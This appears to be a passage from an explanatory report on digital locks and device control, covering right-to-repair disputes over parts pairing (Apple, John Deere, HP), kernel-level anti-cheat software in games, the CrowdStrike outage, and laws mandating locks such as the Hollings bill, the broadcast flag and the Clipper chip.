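Doctorow is right that the bargain behind these laws has changed, but his sales forecast is doubtful. Section 1201 bans imports of unlocking tools, so a Canadian company that sold them to Americans could be prosecuted, as ElcomSoft was. It would also need to keep finding flaws in the iPhone's start-up checks and software as Apple fixed them. In the EU, repealing article 6 might not be enough, because a separate directive restricts tools for removing the protection on computer programs.

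Canada has so far made smaller changes. In November 2024 it enacted two amendments, which Rosborough, in *Canada Enacts Bills Advancing the Right to Repair*, calls complementary. One allows circumvention for diagnosis, maintenance or repair, and the other helps people make products work together. The repair amendment did not clearly legalise selling circumvention tools, so Canadian owners may face much the same gap as Americans.

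In 2024, Canada's Federal Court ruled that the ban on breaking digital locks does not override fair dealing, the country's narrower equivalent of fair use. The case concerned a government employee who had shared the password to a news site. An appeals court set the ruling aside in March 2026 because the publisher had already tried to drop the case (Geist, 2026). The appeals judges did not say whether the lower court was right about copyright, so the question remains open.

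Full repeal would conflict with Canada's promises to other countries. Its trade agreement with the United States and Mexico requires a ban on circumvention. The United States blocked the agreement's renewal in July 2026, according to Global News' *U.S. flags concerns over Canada's ties to China*, but its current term still runs until 2036. Canada has similar obligations under the WIPO treaty and to the EU. Geist (2026) warns in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* that closer ties with Europe would raise some of the same questions about whether Canada can set its own digital policy. If Canada left the North American agreement, it could more easily limit its ban to circumvention that leads to infringement. This would legalise many of the tools Doctorow wants without breaching the WIPO treaty.

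## Parts pairing and the right to repair

American copyright exemptions let owners break many digital locks for repair, but nobody may sell them the tools, so most owners still depend on the manufacturer's repair software. They need it more often because of parts pairing, in which software ties a part to one device. A replacement that a repair shop has fitted correctly may still work less well, or not at all, without the manufacturer's permission.

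### How a device checks a new part

Suppose a repair shop has two broken iPhone 16s, one with a cracked screen and one with a ruined circuit board. The shop moves the good screen from the second phone to the first. When the first phone starts, it reads the screen's serial number, which doesn't match the one on record, and the settings show "Finish Repair" next to the screen's entry.

The owner then updates the phone, connects it to Wi-Fi and starts a program called Repair Assistant, as Apple's *Use Repair Assistant to finish an iPhone or iPad repair* explains. According to Apple's *iPhone Introduction*, this program downloads calibration values that the factory recorded for that screen. It also checks whether the screen came from a phone with a theft lock.

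If the owner skips this step, the screen still works, though perhaps less well. But a new Face ID or Touch ID sensor can't unlock the phone until the owner finishes the repair. On the iPhone 18 Pro, released in September 2026, the camera doesn't work at all until the owner finishes the repair or restores the phone. A battery from another company works, but the phone labels it an unknown part.

On a John Deere tractor, small computers called electronic control units run the engine and many other functions. A farmer can bolt in a new unit, but someone then has to load Deere's software onto it and calibrate it. The *Amended Complaint* (2025) in a lawsuit against Deere by the US Federal Trade Commission and five states alleges that only Deere's dealers had software that could do every such job.

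Many HP printers check each ink cartridge for an HP chip and do not print without one. A refilled cartridge works if it still has its HP chip. HP can change the check through updates, and in September 2016 many of its printers began rejecting rival cartridges that had worked until then.

| Part | Who can authorise it | Without authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone screen | Apple, through its servers | Works, with a warning and possibly worse colours |
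| Deere control unit | Deere's dealers; since 2025, also owners and independent shops with Deere's paid software | May not work with the machine |
| HP ink cartridge | HP | The printer refuses to print |

### Calibration, security and safety

Phone screens need calibration because two from the same factory can show slightly different colours. But a phone can get the right data without its manufacturer deciding whose parts are acceptable. Repair shops once used an inexpensive device to copy the data from an old iPhone screen to its replacement. This preserved True Tone, a feature that adjusts the screen's colours to the light in the room, which Apple otherwise switched off after the screen was replaced.

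Apple also used to hide a battery's condition if the phone didn't recognise the battery. iFixit, which sells parts and publishes repair guides, welcomed Apple's promise that iOS 18, the iPhone software released in September 2024, would stop disabling both features for other companies' parts. A software update was enough to restore them, so the obstacle had been Apple's software rather than the parts.

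Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a part needs calibration or is being deliberately restricted. In 2020, iFixit moved a genuine camera from one iPhone 12 to another. MacRumors' *iPhone 12 Camera Repairs Require Apple's Proprietary System Configuration Tool* (2020) reports that the camera failed to switch to its ultrawide lens and sometimes stopped responding. The camera may have lacked the right calibration data, but independent shops couldn't test that explanation because only Apple's authorised technicians had Apple's configuration tool.

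Apple has a stronger security case for pairing fingerprint and face sensors, since a rigged sensor might help a thief unlock a phone. But it once disabled whole phones when disabling the sensor would have been enough to protect their owners. In early 2016, people who had had the fingerprint sensor replaced by an independent shop complained that an update had made their phones unusable, with the message "Error 53". Apple apologised and released another update that made the phones usable again with the sensor switched off.

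Manufacturers also argue that amateur repairs are dangerous, particularly those involving lithium batteries, which can catch fire. The FTC examined such claims in *Nixing the Fix*, its May 2021 report to Congress, and found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications of repair restrictions. It accepted that batteries can be dangerous, but found that manufacturers had not shown that independent shops were less careful than authorised ones. Pairing is also a poor test of safety because it checks only where a battery came from, so a phone will accept a genuine battery that a careless technician has bent or pierced.

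Deere's opponents say it used environmental law in a similar way. The Clean Air Act forbids tampering with an engine's emission controls, and Deere argued that repair laws would encourage tampering. The FTC's complaint quotes a Deere dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". It also alleges that Deere employees knew of official guidance that owners and independent shops should get the same emissions repair tools as dealers.

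### Theft locks on phones and their parts

Activation Lock, the theft lock Apple introduced in 2013, has better evidence behind it. It ties an iPhone to its owner's account, so a thief who erases the phone still can't set it up. New York's attorney general compared the first five months of 2014 with the same months of 2013 and found that robberies of Apple devices in New York City had fallen by 19%, while robberies of Samsung devices had risen by more than 40%. A general fall in crime would not explain that difference. Some thieves may have switched brands, though, so the lock probably reduced total theft by less than the Apple figure suggests.

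Thieves can still sell a locked phone for parts. London police recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, more than a decade after Apple introduced Activation Lock. Apple (2024) announced in April that it would extend the lock to parts. Repair Assistant won't calibrate a replacement screen from a phone that its owner had locked or reported lost. This should lower the price of stolen parts, but an uncalibrated screen is still worth something, and there is little public evidence so far on whether the change has reduced theft.

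The lock also affects honest repairers. Many people forget to switch it off before they discard a phone. According to PhoneArena, the refurbisher John Bumstead objects that extending the lock to parts makes every component of such a phone useless for repairs. He exaggerates, since some parts work without calibration, but a shop can't clear the lock without the previous owner's account details. Apple knows which account locked each phone, so it could reduce the waste by asking previous owners to remove the lock from phones that reach a recycler.

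In the same announcement, Apple relaxed pairing for used genuine parts. Repair Assistant would calibrate them on the phone itself, and most customers would no longer have to give a phone's serial number when ordering parts. Oregon's governor had signed a law against parts pairing two weeks earlier, but Apple said its engineers had spent two years working on reusing parts, so the law may have affected the timing more than the design.

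### Control of the repair market

Several executives have been frank about the commercial value of these checks. The FTC's complaint quotes one at Deere as saying that when a machine comes into a dealer's shop, "we can control the parts going on the machine". Farmers who do their own repairs may choose cheaper parts. The FTC picked this remark from Deere's files to support its case, but the remark fits Deere's incentives, since parts are a large and profitable part of its business.

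HP's chief executive, Enrique Lores, defended cartridge checks in January 2024 by saying that a cartridge could carry a virus into a printer. Researchers had demonstrated such an attack for HP, but HP knew of no real case, and it could fix flaws in the printer's software without shutting out rival ink. In the same interview, Lores called customers who don't buy HP's supplies a bad investment. HP sells many printers cheaply and earns the money back on ink, so protecting ink sales is a more convincing explanation for the checks than preventing viruses.

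The evidence about Apple's motives is less direct. Apple has an interest in fewer repairs. In January 2019, its chief executive, Tim Cook, named the previous year's discounted battery replacements as one reason for weak iPhone sales. But Apple has since made used parts easier to install, which it would have had little reason to do voluntarily if it cared only about selling new phones.

### What the repair laws ban

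According to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026), repair laws for consumer electronics and other products were in force in California, Colorado, Minnesota, New York, Oregon and Washington by January 2026. Most of these laws require a manufacturer to sell owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals it gives its authorised repairers, but only some of the laws also limit parts pairing.

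| Law | Main products | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York, Minnesota and California | Consumer electronics; in California and Minnesota, also appliances | Manufacturers must supply parts, tools and manuals |
| Colorado, 2023 | Farm machinery | Same, including repair software |
| Oregon, 2024 | Consumer electronics; pairing ban for those made after 1 January 2025 | Same, and no pairing that blocks or degrades repairs |
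| Colorado, 2024, and Washington, 2025 | Consumer electronics, from January 2026 | Similar to Oregon's |
| Texas, 2025 | Consumer electronics, from September 2026 | Manufacturers must supply parts, tools and manuals |
| EU directive, 2024 | Phones, tablets, washing machines, fridges and some other goods, from 31 July 2026 | Manufacturers must offer repairs and may not obstruct them without good reason |

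Suppose a shop wants to fit a $60 screen from an independent factory instead of the phone manufacturer's $200 one. A law like New York's lets the shop buy the $200 screen and the tool that calibrates it, but the manufacturer's software can still make the $60 screen work badly. Oregon's act forbids the manufacturer to use pairing to disable a working part, even one it hasn't approved. Pairing also may not reduce the device's performance or cause misleading warnings that the owner can't dismiss at once. The phone may still read the screen's serial number and display an accurate notice that another company made it.

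The acts in Oregon, Colorado and Washington exempt motor vehicles, medical devices and games consoles. Console makers had argued that repair tools could help people copy games.

There has been little chance to test the pairing bans so far. According to a summary from the Oregon Legislature, the state's attorney general can sue only over violations that occur on or after 1 July 2027. The iPhone 18 Pro's camera may then provide a test. Owners who install a working used camera can finish the repair online if it came from an unlocked phone, but may not be able to if it came from a locked one. A court would have to weigh the ban on pairing against the lock's purpose of deterring theft.

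The EU directive covers more kinds of products but is more open to interpretation. Manufacturers may not use hardware or software to impede repairs unless "legitimate and objective factors", including intellectual property, justify it. In particular, they may not stop independent repairers from using second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that meet legal requirements. The directive doesn't cover printers or tractors. It has applied for only four months, so it is too early to judge compliance.

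Separate EU rules for phones and tablets began to apply in June 2025. They require manufacturers to give professional repairers the software for paired parts and to put a repairability grade on the label. Apple gave the iPhone 18 Pro a C on a scale from A to E, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rates iPhone 18 Pro Slightly Easier to Repair Than 17 Pro* (2026).

### The case against Deere

Before the lawsuit, Deere offered farmers a program called Customer Service ADVISOR. John Deere's *Enhancing Self-Repair Tools* described it as very similar to the dealers' version but without software updates, remote functions or the dealers' troubleshooting database. A farmer couldn't finish replacing a control unit without the software functions. The FTC's complaint quotes a Deere employee predicting that nearly all customers would find the program too expensive, "but then we can't be accused of not making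 it available".

The FTC and the states sued in January 2025, alleging that Deere had illegally monopolised repairs that need the full program. Deere replied that it couldn't monopolise these repairs because its dealers, which are separate businesses, did the work. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston rejected this argument and let the case continue. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* explains that he asked whether Deere had the power to control prices or exclude competitors. The program, a tool for matching software to machines, gave Deere that power because nobody could enter the repair market without access to it.

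Deere launched a better program for owners and independent shops, Operations Center PRO Service, on 31 July 2025. On 8 July 2026 it settled with the FTC and the states without admitting wrongdoing. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2026) sets out the terms, which last ten years. Deere must offer owners and independent shops the same repair functions its dealers have, including what the FTC calls "pairing" new electronic parts with a machine, on fair and reasonable terms. It must also share future repair tools once more than half of its American dealer locations have them.

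Under the order, PRO Service can still verify who is using it and whether that person may work on a particular machine, and Deere can require an independent shop to get the owner's consent. This protects a farmer from a stranger who wants to reprogram her tractor, but Deere can no longer give only its dealers the authority to approve repairs.

The settlement has some gaps. Deere needs approval from an unnamed company that makes engines for some of its machines before it can release certain functions for that company's controllers. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to provide several other functions, including reprogramming without an internet connection, which matters on farms with poor coverage. The order defines access by what dealers receive, so it doesn't clearly require Deere to make its software work with a rival's control unit. A parts-pairing ban like Oregon's would require this if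 it covered tractors.

About a month after the filing, Tallahatchie News reported in *FTC settlement would expand John Deere repair access* that Judge Johnston still had to approve the order. Deere had agreed to comply in the meantime. Ferguson (2026) stressed in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that Deere must consider what farmers can afford when it prices the tools, so that it can't set a price few would pay.

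Farmers had also sued Deere. Deere agreed to pay $99 million to people who had bought dealer repairs since January 2018, and to share repair tools on terms that both sides now say match the FTC's. The payment is 26% to 53% of what dealers overcharged, according to a court document quoted in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026). That implies total overcharges of $187 million to $381 million, or roughly $900 to $1,900 for each of about 200,000 farmers. After legal fees, each would get about $395, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*. Willie Cade, a repair advocate, told 404 Media that farmers could have won far more at trial.

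The judge has given preliminary approval to the farmers' settlement and set a fairness hearing for 19 January 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026). Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer who objects to the settlement, has since asked the court to suspend its deadlines. *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wilson found missing invoices and duplicate entries in the repair records of 13 farms. The court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 4 December.

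Few farmers seem to use the new software so far. A Wired article quoted by Tsai reports that PRO Service had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch, compared with some 1.8 million Deere machines. The daily figure understates how many farmers use it, since each may need it only a few times a year. If each user opened it on ten days a year, there would be 36,500 users in total, or about one for every 50 machines. Wired found that many customers didn't know about the service. Once the judge signs the order, Deere will have 30 days to notify its recent customers of the tools, and it must instruct its dealers to promote them.

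## Anti-cheat software in the operating system's kernel

Tens of millions of people let game companies monitor their computers in return for fairer matches. To play certain online games on a PC, they must install anti-cheat software, which looks for programs that give a player an unfair advantage. The strictest systems include a driver that runs in the kernel. Examples are Riot Games' Vanguard, used for Valorant and League of Legends; EA's Javelin, used for Battlefield and other games; and Activision's Ricochet, used for Call of Duty. EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026) reports 57.1 million players of the games that Javelin protects.

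### Why game companies moved into the kernel

A shooting game often has to send a player's PC the positions of her opponents before they come into view, since they would otherwise appear late. A cheat called a wallhack reads these positions from the PC's memory and shows the opponents through walls. Another, called an aimbot, uses the positions to aim for the player. The game's server can reject an impossible move, such as jumping across the map in an instant, but it cannot easily distinguish an aimbot from a very good player.

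Anti-cheat programs originally ran as ordinary applications. Cheat developers then got their code into the kernel, where it could hide from every application, and game companies followed with kernel drivers of their own. In a June 2026 post, *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*, Riot's anti-cheat lead, Koskinas, asks how an application could detect that Windows itself had become the cheat.

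Banning accounts does little good when a game is free. Koskinas, writing as mirageofpenguins, reported in */dev* in April 2024 that a ready-made League account cost about $1.99. Lawsuits have also had limited effect. In *Anti-Cheat* (2024), Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues found that cheating is not a crime in most countries, and that sites the game maker Bungie had sued were still selling cheats. From the web traffic of 80 cheat-selling sites, they estimated 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and sales of $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. The ranges are wide because they had to guess what share of visitors buy something.

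### From start-up to ban

Vanguard's driver normally loads when Windows starts, because a cheat that reached the kernel first could hide from it. The driver blocks other drivers that have known flaws, and some old ones whose signing certificates cheaters may have stolen. According to Koskinas, it is otherwise idle until a Riot game starts. A player can switch it off at any time, but must then restart the PC before playing. Javelin runs only while a protected game is running, and it uninstalls itself when the player removes the last such game.

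When a player opens a game, Vanguard checks that nothing has interfered with Windows since start-up before letting her connect to Riot's server. During play, anti-cheat systems compare running programs and drivers with blocklists of known cheats. They also search memory for code that doesn't belong to any recognised program, which can reveal cheats that aren't yet on a blocklist.

The software reports what it finds to the game company or the anti-cheat supplier. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) examined four systems and concluded that all of them send out information about the PC, such as its drivers and hardware. One of the four, Easy Anti-Cheat, does so whether or not there is any suspicion of cheating.

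Companies often delay a ban so that the cheat's developer can't work out what gave it away. They then try to ban the computer along with the account, identifying it by the serial numbers of its disks and other parts. A TPM's endorsement key identifies a computer more reliably because it is very hard to change. Koskinas called recognizing banned computers the more important of Riot's two reasons for requiring a TPM. Direct Anonymous Attestation prevents this kind of recognition.

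### Which games require a TPM and Secure Boot

| Game | Anti-cheat system | Requirement on a PC |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Vanguard | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11 |
| League of Legends | Vanguard | TPM 2.0 on Windows 11, since 2024 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Javelin | Secure Boot, since 2025 |
| Battlefield 6 | Javelin | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, since its release in October 2025 |
| Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 | Ricochet | TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, since its release in November 2025 |

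Secure Boot helps against cheats that load before Windows, but a PC that has been tampered with could falsely report that Secure Boot is on. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) therefore announced remote attestation for the release of Black Ops 7. Microsoft's servers check the evidence from the PC, and Activision decides what to do with the result. Techopedia reports that Activision can put players who don't meet the requirements into separate matches.

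### What the companies' figures show

Riot said in April 2024 that as many as 1 in 15 League games worldwide had recently included a bot or a "scripter", a player who lets a program make some of the moves. Vanguard came to League soon afterwards. About three months later, Koskinas wrote in a second */dev* post as mirageofpenguins that 1 in 200 ranked games had a scripter, and that this share had fallen below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. The 1 in 200 figure can't be compared with Riot's earlier one, which includes bots and unranked games. He also reported that bots' playing time had dropped from over a million hours a day to under 5,000. In June 2026 he said about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in Riot's two games had a cheater.

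EA reported that the share of fair matches rose from 93.1% to nearly 98% during Battlefield 6's public test in August 2025. Call of Duty's *Ready for Launch* (2025) claimed that nearly 99% of games in the Black Ops 7 test were free of cheaters.

All these figures are limited because a company can count only the cheating it detects, so undetected cheats make a game look cleaner than it is. The fall in League's bot hours is the most convincing figure, because thousands of clumsy automated players are hard to miss. EA's count of 26.7 million blocked attempts in a year gives little indication of how many succeeded.

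Collins and colleagues measured anti-cheat systems without relying on the companies. In late 2023 they ran 14 tests on the defences of 11 shooting games and ranked the results. They then looked up the prices of cheats for each game on 21 sites. The correlation between the strength of a game's defences and the average price of its cheats was 0.948, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A game's popularity had almost no correlation with price.

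The researchers also followed the status pages of nine sites that sell cheats for 37 days. On average, cheats for Valorant worked 50% of the time, against 86.2% for Counter-Strike 2, whose anti-cheat software doesn't run in the kernel. Eleven games is a small sample, and the sellers wrote the status pages, but buyers' reviews give sellers some reason to be honest.

A kernel driver didn't guarantee a good result. Collins and colleagues ranked Overwatch 2, which had no kernel driver, above Call of Duty: Warzone, where Ricochet's driver detected none of their kernel-level tests. Activision has added to Ricochet since then. Cheats were on sale for every game in the study, so even the best defences only made cheating more expensive and less reliable.

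### How close the software comes to a rootkit

Players often call kernel anti-cheat software a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides deep in a system and gives an intruder control. Dorner and Klausner gave each program one point for each of seven properties typical of rootkits, such as loading at start-up or evading inspection, and called a program rootkit-like if it scored four or more. FACEIT, an anti-cheat program for a competitive gaming platform, scored five and Vanguard four. BattlEye scored three and Easy Anti-Cheat two. Flame, an actual rootkit, scored five.

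The scoring method weights every property equally. All four systems got a point for scrambling their own code to resist analysis, which much commercial software also does, and Vanguard would fall below the threshold without that point. The score also ignores purpose and disclosure. It is still a fair warning about how much damage this software could do if someone hijacked it.

Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025) found in *Watching the Watchers* that Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against kernel changes so that it can do its own monitoring. They still concluded that a PC is safest when its user is playing Fortnite or Valorant. Several anti-cheat systems block flawed drivers that ransomware gangs have used, sometimes sooner than security products do.

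Anti-cheat drivers can themselves have security flaws. In 2022 criminals used a signed driver from the game Genshin Impact to shut down antivirus software before they encrypted a victim's files. They installed the driver themselves, so its flaws also put people at risk who had never installed the game or agreed to its anti-cheat software.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike makes security software for organisations, and its main product also has a kernel driver. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty data file. The file made the driver look for a 21st value where the program supplied only 20, so the driver read memory it should not have touched. An ordinary application that makes this mistake closes, but a kernel driver crashes Windows. This one loaded again at each restart, so many PCs kept crashing until somebody repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the failure hit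 about 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

Javelin's players outnumber those machines several times over, though a crashed gaming PC usually does less harm than a crashed hospital computer. Koskinas argued that Vanguard is largely safe from this kind of failure because its driver loads no downloaded settings at start-up. Vanguard also records whether each start succeeds, and if one fails, it doesn't run again until the player updates or reinstalls it. These are sensible precautions against repeated crashes, but they don't prevent a crash during a game or remove flaws that an attacker could exploit.

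Microsoft said in June 2025 that it would let security companies test Windows features that allow their products to run outside the kernel, but it didn't require them to move their products out. Game companies have also begun to rely more on Windows. Since June 2026, Riot has let players choose an on-demand mode in which Vanguard's driver loads only when they start a Riot game. According to Tom's Hardware, Vanguard no longer has to load when the PC starts because a newer version of Windows 11 records driver activity while Vanguard is off. The mode requires Secure Boot, a TPM and three other protections to be switched on. About 35% of Riot's players already met these requirements, and about 3% had hardware that can't meet them.

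Microsoft is also testing a "baseline protection" status for Windows 11 that programs such as the game launcher Battle.net can read. TechSpot expects a wider release in 2027 (*Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security*, 2026). Killian describes the status as a single yes-or-no attestation in place of many separate checks (*Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*, 2026). If game companies trusted it, they might need less of their own kernel code, but Microsoft would then decide which PCs count as safe.

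### Who can't play

Linux lets a computer's owner change the kernel, so an anti-cheat program running on it can rely on little. Riot had never officially supported League on Linux, but some people played it there until Vanguard arrived. Koskinas counted just over 800 of them on one day in 2024 and judged that letting them stay wasn't worth the risk of cheats. The number who want to play on Linux has probably grown since. In June 2026, Valve began selling the Steam Machine, a Linux-based gaming PC that costs at least $1,049. Homola (2026) notes in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil* that the Steam Machine can't run Battlefield, Valorant or Call of Duty.

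Epic Games' *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) is more hopeful. Epic is rebuilding Easy Anti-Cheat for Linux, has published what a Linux system must provide, and says Fortnite is coming to Linux. Linux players may then be able to play if they accept some of the same restrictions as Windows players.

Some Windows users have had trouble as well. When League players complained in 2024 that Vanguard had broken their PCs, Riot replied that it had not confirmed any case of ruined hardware, according to PC Gamer. But Koskinas later acknowledged that the TPM requirement had led a few players to change a firmware setting that could stop Windows from starting. EA said that 1.5% of Battlefield 6 players on PC could not turn on Secure Boot.

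Hardware bans can also affect the wrong person. A Valorant player said in October 2026 that a second-hand processor had carried over its previous owner's ban (Litchfield, 2026, *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*), though Riot disputed parts of the story. The claim is plausible in principle because many processors now contain the TPM. Riot puts its false bans in League at fewer than 1 in 10,000, which would be at most 17 of the first 175,000 bans, but this rate leaves out people who bought or borrowed banned hardware.

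### What players agree to

EA tells players that Javelin works at kernel level and when it runs, and Riot publishes long explanations of its software. Players know much less about what the software examines, because the companies keep their detection methods secret from cheaters. Riot says its driver isn't there to collect more data, since an ordinary application can already see what it needs. That is a fair point about privacy, but players still have to take Riot's word for what it does with the data.

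Players who object to a kernel driver can choose another game, such as Counter-Strike 2, or play on a console, though a console is itself a locked machine. Their consent to the driver is therefore fairly meaningful for a new game like Battlefield 6. It was less meaningful for League, which was about 15 years old when Riot added Vanguard. Players who refused lost access to a game on which they might have spent years of practice and a good deal of money.

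Good surveys of players' views are scarce, so the best evidence is their behavior. During the Battlefield 6 test, the share of players with Secure Boot on rose from 62.5% to 92.5%. Most players evidently thought the game was worth changing their firmware settings for, though anyone who gave up and left would also have raised the percentage.

An honest player benefits from the anti-cheat software on other players' PCs but gains almost nothing from the copy on her own. If 1 player in 100 cheated, she would meet at least one cheater in about 9% of ten-player matches and 47% of 64-player matches. She therefore has a good reason to accept monitoring as long as the others must accept it too. Schoen's Owner Override would undermine that condition, because cheaters could use it to make their PCs misreport what software they are running.

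A game could instead let people decline the software and play in a separate group. Suppose it has a million players, of whom 10,000 cheat. All the cheaters decline, along with 50,000 honest players who care about privacy. One in six players in the unmonitored group is then a cheater, and an honest player there meets at least one cheater in about 81% of ten-player matches. Many of the 50,000 would soon install the software, which would raise the share of cheaters among those who remained.

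## Laws that would put a lock in every device

A player who objects to kernel anti-cheat software can choose another game, but buyers have no such choice when a law requires the same lock in every device of a certain kind. American senators proposed the broadest such law in 2002, when film studios feared that broadband would let people swap films as easily as they already swapped songs.

### The Hollings bill

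At a February 2002 hearing, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Content in a Digital Age* (2002), the committee's chairman, Senator Fritz Hollings, cited as a precedent a 1962 law requiring new televisions to receive every channel. On 21 March, with five co-sponsors from both parties, he introduced a bill that would have taken abilities away from computers, whereas the 1962 law had added one to televisions.

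A 2002 U.S. Senate bill, the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*, applied to every "digital media device", which it defined as any hardware or software that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, turns them into pictures or sound, or retrieves them and passes them on. Copyright protects almost everything people write, so the definition covered every PC, as well as word processors, web browsers and the command that copies a file.

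The bill would have given device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups 12 months to agree on a standard lock. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, would then have made their standard compulsory or, if they had failed to agree, written one itself. If the FCC had written the standard and used all the time the bill allowed, its rule would have taken effect about three years and one month after the bill became law.

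From then on, it would have been illegal to sell a new device without the lock or to knowingly remove the lock from any device. The penalties would have been the same as for violating section 1201, the American ban on breaking digital locks. The bill protected home copying of television programmes and required the FCC to take account of fair use. It also called for any software in the standard to be "based on open source code". Owners could have read that code, but they could not lawfully have altered it on their own machines.

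The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson warned in a USENIX conference slide titled *S. 2048* that the bill would probably outlaw open-source media players and general-purpose computers. The bill called for locks "resistant to attack", but an owner who can replace the kernel can remove any lock that runs on top of it. The FCC might therefore have had to require locked start-up software on every PC.

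Disney and other film companies campaigned for the bill. On the day Hollings introduced it, McCullagh (2002), in *Text of Sen. Hollings' revised SSSCA, now called the CBDTPA*, collected statements from both sides, including one from three technology trade groups opposing it. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the committee responsible for copyright, also opposed it. The bill never came to a vote. Hollings lost his chairmanship in January 2003, when Republicans took control of the Senate. That month, the record companies' association agreed with two of the technology groups to oppose compulsory locks, so the film studios lost their most natural ally.

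### The broadcast flag

The studios had more success with a narrower request. A broadcaster can add a marker, called the broadcast flag, to a digital television signal. The programme stays unencrypted, so a receiver that ignores the flag works normally. In November 2003 the FCC therefore ordered manufacturers to make receivers that obey it. Under the order, a receiver that detected the flag could send the programme only to recorders and outputs with approved protection. According to *Copyright Protection of Digital Television* (Welborn, 2005), the aim was to prevent unauthorised redistribution, so viewers could still have recorded programmes at home.

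Manufacturers also had to make the check hard for ordinary users to remove. This would have excluded open-source television software, because anyone can delete the code that checks for the flag. The rule covered digital receivers made from 1 July 2005, including tuner cards for PCs.

Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rule in court. The D.C. Circuit struck it down on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before it was due to start. The FCC had cited no specific law that let it regulate what people do with a receiver after a broadcast, and had relied instead on an implied power over matters connected with its main duties (*Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al*, 2005). The judges wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it some (quoted in *Court Lowers Broadcast Flag*).

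The ruling left Congress free to give the FCC that power. The film industry promised to ask for it, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but Congress never agreed, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011.

### Encrypted television without a mandate

Broadcasters have since found a way to restrict receivers without a government order to manufacturers. Many American stations now also broadcast in a newer format, ATSC 3.0 (marketed as NextGen TV), and some encrypt that signal. A receiver needs the right keys to show an encrypted broadcast, and to get them its manufacturer has to accept the terms of A3SA, an industry body. This private licence can do much of what the FCC's rule would have done.

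The FCC acknowledged that many viewers could not watch some of these channels "on equipment they purchased specifically for that purpose", as quoted in TV Tech's *FCC Plots a Murky Roadmap for the NextGen TV Transition*. In October 2025 it asked the public whether the encryption complies with communications law, according to Lon.TV's *The FCC Vote on ATSC 3.0 Opens a New Comment Period*. The last comments were due on 18 February 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have made a rule on encryption since.

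The National Association of Broadcasters argues in its *ATSC 3.0 FNPRM Comments* that encryption stops companies from retransmitting programmes without permission. Gray, which owns many stations, told the FCC that professional sports leagues demand DRM wherever it is technically feasible, according to TV Tech's *Gray Stresses Importance of DRM for NextGen TV in FCC Sports Probe*. The consumer group Public Knowledge objects that free television is becoming "conditional, license-controlled access" (quoted in TV Tech's *Securing the Future of Broadcast TV in the U.S.*).

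Stations generally still broadcast the same programmes unencrypted in the older format, so for now the encryption protects little and its harm to viewers is limited. Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on ATSC 3.0 Transition Issues* describes an FCC proposal to let each station decide when to switch off the older signal. This would increase both the protection and the harm.

The dispute intensified over a nationwide test of emergency alerts on 17 November 2026. SiliconDust, whose HDHomeRun tuners can't decrypt the protected channels, asked broadcasters to suspend encryption for the test so everyone could receive the alert. AWARN, an emergency-alert alliance, called the request "inappropriate" (Kurz, *AWARN*, 2026). The broadcasters' association blamed SiliconDust's own design choices and said few receivers were affected, according to Lon.TV. Three services dropped their encryption for the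 test, but most did not (*Silicondust*, Radio & Television Business Report, 2026).

### Wiretaps, web filters and a state app

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It would encrypt phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Adoption was voluntary, but the government hoped its own large orders would make the chip the standard.

Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data that contained the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was correct.

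In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed how to defeat the Clipper chip's police access. The block of data that was supposed to give police the key was checked with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. Blaze's equipment needed about 38 thousandths of a second per attempt, or a little over 40 minutes on average. The two chips would still encrypt the conversation, but police would find only random data where the key should be. A 40-minute wait is impractical for most phone calls, though not for stored messages. Customers had a simpler reason to avoid Clipper, since they could get encryption elsewhere that gave police no access, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

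In May 2009 China ordered that every PC sold there from 1 July include Green Dam, a program that blocked pornography and some political material. Researchers at the University of Michigan found within a day that any website could exploit a flaw in Green Dam to take control of the computer. If the order had gone ahead, tens of millions of new PCs would have had the same flaw. Foreign manufacturers and the American government protested, and China postponed the order the day before it was due to take effect. In August it said schools and internet cafés would need the program but home users would not.

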